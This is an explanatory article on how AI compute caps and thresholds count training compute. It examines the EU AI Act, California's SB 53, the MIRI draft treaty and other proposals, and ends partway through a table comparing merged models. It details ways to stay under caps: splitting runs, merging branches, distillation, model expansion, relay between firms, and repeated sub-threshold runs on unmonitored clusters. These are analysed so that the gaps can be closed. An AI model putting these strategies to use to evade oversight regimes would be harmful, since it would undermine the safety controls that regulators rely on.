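# Rules against splitting, combining or distilling AI training runs to stay under compute caps

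## Compute caps and the question of what is counted

A compute cap limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train an AI model. Several draft treaties on AI contain one. The European Union's AI Act has a milder measure, a compute threshold, which is the number of operations at which extra duties begin. Both caps and thresholds need a rule about which operations count. A developer can divide the work over several training runs, build on an existing model, combine several models into one, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Any of these can keep the last run under the cap or threshold even though the finished model took far more computing to produce.

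### Training compute and why rules use it

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, or weights (the stored numbers that determine what it does with an input), to improve its outputs. This takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, by contrast, is the rate at which a chip performs these operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

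Rules use training compute mainly because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Researchers have found regular curves, called scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces this pattern for 231 language models. Compute is less closely linked to performance on practical tasks, and it is a poor guide to any single skill.

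Developers also know how much compute a run will use earlier than they know most other measures of risk, because using thousands of chips for several months takes planning. Erben and colleagues guess, from limited public information, that a developer can be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the main run starts, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. Outsiders can also roughly check the compute figure from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without seeing the model's design, and cloud companies that rent out chips have records of both. Erben and colleagues doubt that such checks can be comprehensive without new legal powers.

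Even so, compute is not a measure of danger. The law article cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a developer could stay under a fixed cap of 10^25 FLOP and train a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP when legislators set the cap.

### Two ways to estimate it

The first estimate starts from the model's design:

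C = 6 × parameters × tokens

C is training compute, and tokens are the word fragments into which developers cut training text. The six comes from the way training works. Running one token forward through the network costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, so that the two passes together come to six. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the AI Act, apply the formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

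6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

In some large models, only part of the network processes each token, so the short formula counts only the active parameters. The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6 percent.

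The second estimate starts from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It usually lies between 20 and 60 percent in language model training, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The European Commission takes as an example a language model with one billion parameters, trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s each. Chip-hours already combine the number of chips with the time, and the Commission assumes a utilisation of one half:

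370,000 × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

(The Commission gives 6.5.) Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of that size would perform 10^25 FLOP in about eighteen days.

The two methods agree well enough for a regulator who needs only the right order of magnitude. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models with enough published detail to use both, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The European Commission lets developers use either method and accepts an error of 30 percent. That error matters more when a developer aims to stay just under a threshold. With a 30 percent error, a training run reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10^25, which exceeds a threshold of 10^25.

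### The numbers in laws and plans

| Training compute | Source | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit | Ban | Proposal |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The Act presumes systemic risk; duties to notify, evaluate and report follow | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
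| 10^26 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Duty to report to the government | No longer in force; President Trump revoked the order on entering office |
| 10^27 FLOP | Plan by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute | Ban | Proposal |
| 10^27 FLOP | Plan by Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and colleagues | Ban | Proposal |

The European threshold is the only one in the table that is binding today. Outside the table, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that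 the model will cross it. The provider can argue that the model is, exceptionally, not among the most advanced, but bears the burden of proof. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the AI Act's compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, arguing that the current figure covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although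 experts and EU governments had urged one.

Thresholds in treaty proposals vary much more widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that they are mostly lower than those in domestic laws, ranging from 10^21 FLOP in a 2023 proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil to 10^25 in one by the campaign group PauseAI. Miotti is therefore associated with two figures that differ by a factor of a million. Some proposals set several thresholds. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for example, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25.

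Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, was trained with nearly four times the compute of the European threshold and 38 times the MIRI figure. Some existing models would therefore already be well above a cap at the lower end of the range, and some of those, including Llama, are free for anyone to download.

### Why avoidance matters more under a ban

Suppose a developer trims a model's training to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to escape the European duties. The developer avoids notification, evaluations, incident reports and security measures, and the public loses some warning. The loss is real but limited, because the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using thresholds this way, as a first filter that prompts a closer look,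 and such a filter can be useful even if it lets some models through.

Under a ban, a developer who avoids the rule gets the forbidden model, so the motive to avoid it grows with that model's value. The damage from a single success grows as well. People generally propose bans because they think a model past some level of ability could cause irreversible harm, so discovering a violation late is not much better than never discovering it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposed agreements, including the three in the table, builds its analysis on the principle that a control regime has to cover capacity wherever there is enough of it to violate the agreement, a stricter standard than anyone would ask of a notification rule.

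Counting too much compute also does more harm under a cap than under a threshold. A developer wrongly caught by a threshold has to file a form and argue its case with EU regulators, while a cap would prohibit the model. A cap therefore needs a counting rule that is both harder to evade and less likely to catch harmless work, and it is not obvious that one rule can be both.

Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of "cumulative compute" creates an incentive for designs that comply with its letter but defeat its purpose, so the definition could need constant revision. In 2025 they saw no sign that developers were combining models to hide compute. But the only threshold then in force imposed duties rather than a ban, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring those duties, so this is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a ban.

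### Four units of counting

There is no agreed standard for what training compute includes. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, the large run that first gives a model its general abilities. They leave out earlier test runs and all post-training (later training of the same weights). Under the EU's AI Act, the amount counted is cumulative and covers several activities besides pre-training. These differences reflect a choice between counting a single run and counting several activities together.

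Per-run accounting compares each training run with the cap separately. A training run is one continuous process that adjusts a model's weights, though legal texts define its boundaries differently and the MIRI draft has its own definition. Per-model accounting adds up all the training that one model's weights have received across all runs.

Per-lineage accounting counts the compute of a model's whole lineage, meaning the model itself and every earlier model whose weights or outputs went into it. Aguirre's plan uses a counting rule of this type. Per-developer accounting adds up the compute of everything that one organisation trains, whether or not the models are related. Limits on the FLOP/s that an organisation may command are a similar approach.

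The first three of these totals are in order of increasing strictness, since a model's total is at least as large as that of its biggest run, and its lineage's total is at least as large as its own. The developer total doesn't fit this order, because it includes unrelated models but excludes any part of a lineage that was trained at another company.

The units also differ in what is needed to apply them. The records of one job on one cluster are enough for a per-run count. A lineage count needs the training history of every ancestor model, including those that other firms trained, and a developer count needs a decision about which subsidiaries and partners belong to the developer.

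### Five cases under a cap of 10^25

Suppose a law forbids training above 10^25 FLOP but does not define the unit of training to which the cap applies. In each of the following cases, the last run stays below the cap. The figures are invented and treated as exact to exclude measurement error.

1. Stages. A developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which training can resume. Three further runs of 7 × 10^24 each follow, every one starting where the previous one stopped. The largest run is 9 × 10^24 and the four together come to 3 × 10^25. On a cluster the size of Meta's, the first run would last about sixteen days and each of the others twelve or thirteen. The proportions are unusual. Erben and colleagues put the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, one part of its post-training, at about 1 percent of its pre-training compute, and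 the whole post-training of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 20 percent of its total. In this case 70 percent of the compute comes after pre-training. A per-run cap would itself be a reason to work that way.

2. Merging. A developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes four copies, and trains each copy on different data with another 3 × 10^24. The developer then merges the four branches by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute. Each branch has 9 × 10^24 behind it, counting the base. The merged model has 1.8 × 10^25 behind it if the base counts once, and 3.6 × 10^25 if someone simply adds up the four branch totals and so counts the base four times. Whether four averaged branches are as capable as one model that received 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a single run is a further question, and it bears on which total a cap ought to use.

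3. Distillation. A teacher model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A developer spends 5 × 10^23 on having it write training data, known as synthetic data, and then trains a smaller student model to imitate those outputs, using 8 × 10^24. At two operations per parameter for each token, the middle figure would buy roughly 600 billion tokens from a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The student's total is 8 × 10^24 by its own training alone, 8.5 × 10^24 with the data, and 3.85 × 10^25 with the teacher. The teacher is itself three times over the cap, so the case presupposes that it is older than the law, comes from a country outside the agreement, or had special permission.

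4. Siblings. One developer trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each. They share no weights, and none learns from another's outputs. Together they took 9 × 10^25, nine times the cap. Nothing in the numbers reveals the purpose. The ten could be separate products for separate markets, or ten attempts at the same goal in which the staff apply to each model what they learned from the one before.

5. Relay. One firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and openly releases the weights. A second firm, with no connection to the first, downloads them and trains the model for another 9 × 10^24, which makes it a downstream modifier, someone other than the original developer who trains an existing model further. The resulting model has had 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training, yet neither firm has spent more than 9 × 10^24. The first has no say over what others do with weights it has published. The second may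 not know how close to the cap it started, since developers seldom report their training compute.

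## Training one model in several runs

Splitting a training run takes a developer almost no extra work. Developers of large models already save checkpoints throughout a run so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. If a checkpoint holds both the weights and the internal state of the training algorithm, the developer can stop, wait a month and carry on from the same point. The finished model will be as capable as one from an unbroken run. Later stages that use different data are still the same kind of activity. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, note that pre-training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and specially chosen set of data) rely on the same operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects.

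Per-run accounting would allow the model in case 1, because its largest run, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, is 10 percent below the cap. Per-model accounting would forbid it, because the four runs total three times the cap. On a cluster the size of Meta's, the developer would pass the cap less than two days into the second run, with about five weeks of training left.

A per-run rule also needs a test for when a run ends. If any pause counts, a power cut would split one run into two, but if the pause must last at least thirty days, a developer could wait that long to start a new run. A regulator could instead treat all the stages a developer planned together as one run, but would then have to prove what the developer had planned. Per-model accounting avoids the problem because a model's total training compute is the same however the training is divided into runs.

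### Later training in American rules

Executive Order 14110, since revoked, applied to any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward that total. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define more detailed technical conditions, which could have settled the question, but the Secretary had not done so when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote.

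California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, addressed fine-tuning, but only of models that were already large. It covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or a derivative of one. On Pistillo and Villalobos's reading, later training of a smaller model therefore never counted. If the figures of case 1 are multiplied by ten to match the bill's higher threshold, the developer trains once with 9 × 10^25 operations and then three times with 7 × 10^25. The total is 3 × 10^26, but the bill would not have covered the model at any stage. A court might have disagreed, since the words "trained using" in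 the main definition are broad enough to include later runs. But the separate clause on fine-tuning suggests that the drafters had only the original training in mind.

SB 53, which California enacted a year later, closed this gap. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), its threshold of 10^26 covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) or other material modification of the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative. With the same tenfold figures, the developer would cross the threshold early in the second run.

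The US AI Diffusion Rule, an export control that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration later rescinded, also counted training compute cumulatively. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with 10^26 or more operations. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that this total included later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating data. The rule did not control open-weight models, but Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that it did control a closed model built on an open one if the extra training exceeded a set share. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reports that controlled weights produced abroad stayed controlled after fine-tuning.

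The rule needed more than a simple sum of all training compute, because under such a sum, someone who makes a tiny change to a very large public model ends up holding a model above the threshold.

### The European rule

The EU AI Act counts cumulative compute, so it already adds up successive runs. It is less obvious which runs belong to the same model. The European Commission takes a broad view in its guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and anything the provider later does to the model belongs to the same model. This includes work done by others on the provider's behalf and work done after the model has gone on sale.

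A developer could not avoid this by calling the first run of 9 × 10^24 an experiment and the second one the "large pre-training run", even though the guidelines place small experimental runs before the lifecycle. When a developer starts from existing weights or merges them, the compute that produced those weights also counts. Providers may leave out the compute spent on testing a model, and on experiments that improve it only through what the staff learned.

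The guidelines also require a provider to estimate the cumulative total before the large run begins. A developer who planned all four runs of case 1 would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of making that estimate. A developer who planned only the first could notify it later, but would have to track the total for as long as the model exists and give notice once a further run was going to push it over 10^25.

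Recital 111 of the Act, which explains what "cumulative" means, refers to activities that enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". A provider could therefore release a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, train it further while customers are using it, and argue that the later compute does not count. The lifecycle approach in the Commission's guidelines rules this out, but the guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act, and no court has yet confirmed the Commission's approach.

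A cap that used the same count would forbid some things that a threshold only makes more burdensome. A model that had reached the cap could never receive more training, even to remove a dangerous behaviour that users had discovered, so developers would have to reserve some compute for repairs. They would need to reserve little if fine-tuning takes 1 percent of the compute, as it often does. But post-training accounts for about a fifth of the total in a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1, so the developer of such a model would have to stop pre-training at about 8 × 10^24 to stay within a cap of 10^25, and earlier still to leave compute for repairs.

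### The draft agreement from MIRI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose three limits, all of which apply to a training run:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may carry out a post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Any training of a model that is older than the agreement counts as post-training.
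- A run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval. The developer must hand over the code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the compute in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing. Such a run may use only techniques from an approved list.

Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need neither to report a run nor to ask permission.

Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many trial versions of a model under different settings. Oddly, this means a hundred trials with separate sets of weights can be one run, while a hundred successive rounds of training on the same weights are a hundred runs. A lawyer might argue that a planned series of rounds is also a single "process".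 The definition of post-training supports the opposite reading, because it treats training after the first stage as a separate run.

The draft's articles, notes and appendices contain no rule for adding together the compute used in successive runs. Yet the notes on Article II describe the limits as covering "the total operations used to train an AI", which is a per-model count. Scher and colleagues may well have meant to limit that total. If so, the articles fail to do it, and a government that wanted to exploit the gap would rely on the articles rather than the notes.

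The low limit on post-training stops the simplest version of case 1. If the figures are divided by ten to match the draft, the developer starts with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and wants to add three runs of 7 × 10^23, each seven times the post-training limit. But the developer could add the same 2.1 × 10^24 in twenty-one runs of 10^23, none of which breaks a limit. Each run would need approval, and either country's inspectors could refuse it, but they would have to rely on their own judgement because the counting rule gives them no ground for refusal.

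Below 10^22 FLOP there are no inspectors to refuse. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, to stay outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 such chips at about $500,000 in 2025. They calculate that these chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, assuming a low-precision number format that doubles the chips' speed and a utilisation of one half. That is fifty runs a year:

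50 × 10^22 = 5 × 10^23 FLOP

By the end of the year, the owner would have trained the model with five times the post-training limit without making a single run that required a report. A second cluster would not speed up this series, because each run starts from the previous run's checkpoint.

How much such runs could improve a model depends on whether they are used for pre-training or post-training. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a year of runs on 16 chips would add only an eighth to that. That much extra pre-training would make little difference. But if post-training made up about a fifth of R1's total, it took around 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the owner of the 16 chips could repeat more than half of that work in a year. Post-training on this scale can teach a model a good deal, especially if methods have improved in the meantime.

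The gap is wider inside the monitored facilities. A cluster of 10,000 H100s reaches 10^22 FLOP in about seventeen minutes. Article IV lets anyone carry out runs below that size "without oversight or approval", so on a literal reading the operator could resume the same model a hundred times and reach the 10^24 cap in 1.2 days. Monitors at the site would surely notice, since their job is to prevent large-scale training on the chips. They could appeal to Article I, which forbids activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. Article VIII would help them less, because it restricts research into training methods that evade the limits, and resuming from a checkpoint is a standard technique that requires no research.

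A short amendment would close most of this gap by adding to each run's compute the compute of all earlier runs that produced its starting weights. But Scher and colleagues had a good reason not to apply such a total to every model. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, many of them public, and a total would forbid even the smallest adjustment to any of them. For models older than the agreement, the count could start on the day the agreement takes effect, and all later training combined would have to stay within 10^23 FLOP. The owner of 16 chips would then reach the limit after 73 days. Nobody would have reported any of those runs, so the amendment would make the series illegal without making it easier to discover.

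### Leaving small changes out of the count

Pistillo and Villalobos argue that only some fine-tuning should count. Much fine-tuning makes models safer or adapts them to a narrow task, and there is far too much of it for a regulator to track. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than a million, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Pistillo and Villalobos propose to count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the compute used to train the original model, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They argue that fine-tuning above this threshold amounts to retraining the model.

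They derive the figure from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 with their language model Chinchilla. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. In the Chinchilla data, the loss of similar models varies by about 1 percent, so Pistillo and Villalobos require a fall of 2 percent before they accept, with 95 percent confidence, that a model has improved. They take loss to fall in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. The compute needed for a 2 percent fall is then

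0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original amount. That is an increase of 14.4 percent, which they round up to 15.

The arithmetic is correct, but the exponent does not fit this use, because in the Chinchilla law 0.15 describes only the part of the loss that more training can remove. The law also contains a constant of 1.69, which no amount of compute reduces. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the law gives a total loss of about 1.94, of which only about 0.25 is removable. Cutting the total by 2 percent requires cutting the removable part by about 16 percent, which takes roughly three times the compute. By the standard Pistillo and Villalobos chose, 15 percent more training of the same kind would be too little to detect.

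Well-chosen training can also achieve much more than the general law predicts. Pistillo and Villalobos cite the technique UL2R, which greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks with between 0.1 and 1 percent of the original compute. The fifteen percent threshold is therefore a convention and doesn't mark a sharp change in capability. It may still be useful if it exempts most harmless work and limits how much training a developer can do uncounted.

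The words "in the aggregate" are essential to that second point, because without them a developer could add 14 percent five times and almost double the model's compute. The aggregate limit means that a model under a cap of 10^25 could reach at most 1.15 × 10^25 before the later runs count. That excess is smaller than the 30 percent error that the European Commission accepts in compute estimates. In case 1, the later runs come to 233 percent of the first, so all of them count. The rule would now cover more than Pistillo and Villalobos probably expected, because post-training a model like DeepSeek-R1 takes about a quarter as much compute as pre-training it.

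They also claim that, under their rule, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. This does not follow. Fifteen percent more training takes such a model to 1.7 × 10^25, far below the threshold. For an addition of 15 percent to reach 10^26, the model has to start from at least

10^26 / 1.15 ≈ 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Pistillo and Villalobos may have taken 15 percent of the threshold, which is 1.5 × 10^25 and would be the fine-tuning allowance for a model already at 10^26. A model of 1.5 × 10^25 could reach the threshold only if its developer added almost six times its original compute, which no one would call fine-tuning. To support their argument that the rule is practical, they count the developers with models above 1.5 × 10^25 and find fewer than ten. The correct starting point leaves even fewer developers to watch, which strengthens that argument.

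### Growing a small model into a larger one

A developer can also enlarge a model between runs, which is called model expansion. The developer trains a small model, copies its weights into part of a larger network and then trains that network. The developer can derive the additional weights from the existing ones, for instance by duplicating layers, or set them separately. Because part of the network already works, the larger model learns faster than it would from scratch.

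Pistillo and Villalobos collected studies from 2022 to 2024 that reported savings of 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to reach the same performance. Savings varied with the method and the model. Sheng Shen and colleagues saved up to 22 percent with language models. Peihao Wang and colleagues started from models half the final size and saved 45 percent on BERT-Base and 23 percent on GPT2-Medium, two early language models. The 76 percent figure comes from Yu Pan's work on an image model, and the same method saved 39 and 60 percent on two language models. All these models have a few hundred million parameters at most, about a thousandth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so the results are weak evidence for what a developer could save near 10^25 FLOP.

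Developers can use model expansion to get around a cap in two ways, and per-model accounting prevents only one of them. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, expands it, and trains the result with another 6 × 10^24. Each run is below a cap of 10^25 FLOP, but the total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above it. Pistillo and Villalobos thought that the AI Act's cumulative count would probably include both runs, and the rule on existing weights in the Commission's later guidelines confirms this.

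Now suppose that the two runs take 2 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 9 × 10^24, so the model is below the cap whether the runs are counted separately or together. But if expansion saved half the compute, the model would match one that took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose lowering the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest reported saving.

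Setting a lower compute limit for expansion alone treats it as a special case, when it is one of many ways to train more efficiently. Saving half the compute equals about nine months of ordinary progress in algorithms, at the rate cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. A better optimiser or cleaner data can save as much, and no one proposes a separate threshold for developers who use them. Developers facing a lower limit for expansion would switch to these other methods. Lowering the cap for everyone as methods improve would account for all of these savings.

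### When someone else continues the training

The EU's broad idea of a single model applies only to the provider and those who work on its behalf. Under the European Commission's separate test for downstream modifiers, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the training compute of "the original model". The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It expected few modifiers to exceed the threshold in 2025 and more to do so later. Those who exceed it must document only their own changes. If the original model counted as posing a systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier also takes on the heavier duties.

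Modifiers often do not know how much compute the original model took. If they cannot estimate it either, the guidelines replace the unknown figure with a legal threshold. The limit becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other general-purpose model. Modifiers of these other models are therefore much better off if they know the real figure. Someone who adds 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 is under the limit if they know the original figure, but uses about eighty times the limit if they can neither find nor estimate it.

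Suppose that three unrelated firms work on such a model in turn, and each adds 30 percent to what it received:

| Stage | Compute added (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Share of the model it started from | Share of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | – | 9.0 × 10^24 | – | – |
| Firm A | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.17 × 10^25 | 30% | 30% |
| Firm B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.52 × 10^25 | 30% | 39% |
| Firm C | 4.6 × 10^24 | 1.98 × 10^25 | 30% | 51% |

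The final model was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold. If "the original model" means the one each firm started from, no firm exceeds a third of that model's training compute, so none becomes a provider. If it means the first model in the chain, firms B and C exceed a third and become providers. Each would then have to count the compute used to train the weights it took over, which puts both of their models above 10^25 FLOP.

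The guidelines do not settle which reading is right. Recital 97 of the AI Act supports the first, because it describes modification as producing "new models", each of which could be the original for the next firm. The logic of the test supports the second, because a firm that stays under a third does not become a provider. After firm A's work, the developer of the first model is therefore still the only provider in the chain, and it would be strange to measure firm B against a model that has no provider of its own.

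Even the stricter reading leaves a gap, because the test applies to each modifier separately. Three firms that each added 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP would all stay below a third of the first model's compute, but together they would bring the total to 1.77 × 10^25 FLOP. To prevent this, the Commission would have to add up the modifications as well as keep the first model as the baseline, much as Pistillo and Villalobos do with their 15 percent figure. If one organisation were behind all three firms, the existing rule on work done on a provider's behalf would already combine their modifications, if the Commission could prove the connection.

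The European Commission has said it will review the guidelines when experience or changes in technology require it, and that its approach to modifiers in particular may change. In April 2026, its Q&A page on the guidelines still gave the one-third test, with no mention of a revision.

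## Merging separately trained models

A developer who resumes a model from checkpoints has to train it in consecutive stages. With merging, several teams can each train a copy of the model at the same time, and the developer combines the copies at the end. Combining them takes almost no compute, so under per-run accounting the developer would comply as long as the largest single run stayed under the cap. The quality of the combined model depends on the merging method and on how far the copies have diverged.

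### How developers combine models

The simplest method is to average the weights. Two models of the same design have weights in the same positions, so a developer can average each weight in one model with the matching weight in the other.

Developers often merge checkpoints from a single run. Neighbouring checkpoints differ partly by chance, and averaging them cancels some of the noise. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, usually falls towards the end of a run. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that keeping the rate constant and averaging checkpoints can match the results of lowering it. *WSM* (2025) gives a theoretical account of why the two methods are nearly equivalent. The final base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super model was an average of checkpoints, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

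Task arithmetic works with differences instead. A developer fine-tunes several copies of a base model on different subjects and subtracts the base from each copy. What remains, the task vector, is the change that the fine-tuning made. In the notation of Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + (c / k) × (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ)

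where θ₀ is the base, v₁ to vₖ are the task vectors and c sets how strongly to apply them. With c = 1 the formula gives the plain average of the k models. Two popular variants, TIES and DARE, first trim or rescale the task vectors so that they conflict less.

*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that applies merging to pre-training. The developer copies a partly trained model and trains each copy on one kind of text, such as legal or scientific writing, with no communication between the machines training different copies. The developer can then keep the copies separate and combine their predictions, or average their weights to make a single model.

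Another method combines the copies into a single mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of an ordinary (dense) language model has an attention part, which relates the tokens of a text to one another, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feedforward parts, called experts, and a small network called a router selects which of them process each token. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) keeps every copy's feedforward parts as experts, averages the attention parts, and then briefly trains the whole model so that the router learns which experts to select.

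Companies merge models for reasons unrelated to compute caps. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a model for business customers, describes two rounds of merging during post-training, which let separate teams improve different abilities at the same time. Erben and colleagues note that merging parallel branches is standard at some developers.

### Why averaging needs a common ancestor

Averaging the weights of separately trained models usually fails if the models started from different random weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averages of models pre-trained from scratch scored close to random guessing. When the separate runs only continued the pre-training of an existing model, averaging worked and slightly outperformed pooling the models' predictions.

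The difference arises because the neurons in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the output. Suppose that in one model neuron 1 responds to French and neuron 2 to numbers, while an independently trained model has them the other way round. Averaging the models produces two neurons that each respond weakly to both. Copies of a partly trained model avoid this because the layout settles before they separate. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) traces the finding to a 2020 experiment by Frankle and colleagues, who could blend networks without much loss if they shared a partly trained starting point.

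Copies of the same model can still fail to merge if they are trained extensively after being separated. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Averaging copies that had received only post-training raised the overall score from 31.3 to 36.9. When the mathematics and code copies had also gone through mid-training, a further stage of pre-training on large specialised text collections, the averaged model scored 6.5 and had lost nearly all its abilities.

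Researchers have also begun to merge models with no common ancestor, by first rearranging one to match the other. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, were the first to find blends of independently trained GPT-2 models that perform about as well as the originals. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends such results to much larger models. A rule for counting compute should cover these merges too, even though a blend that only matches the originals gives developers no reason to use twice the compute.

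### Merged models and single runs compared

A few experiments compare a combined model with a single run that used the same compute. The first two rows of the table show average test scores (higher is better), and the last two show prediction losses (lower is better).

| Experiment | Base model | Weights averaged | Models joined by a router | Single run, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, three added experts | 36.9 | 42.2 | 47.8 | 46.3 |
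| Shi and colleagues, OLMo-2 | 43.1 | – | 52.8 | 49.8 |
| Kumaresan, 410 million parameters | 2.651 | 2.486 | 2.218 | 2.229 |
| Kumaresan, 1 billion parameters | 2.474 | – | 2.090 | 2.097 |

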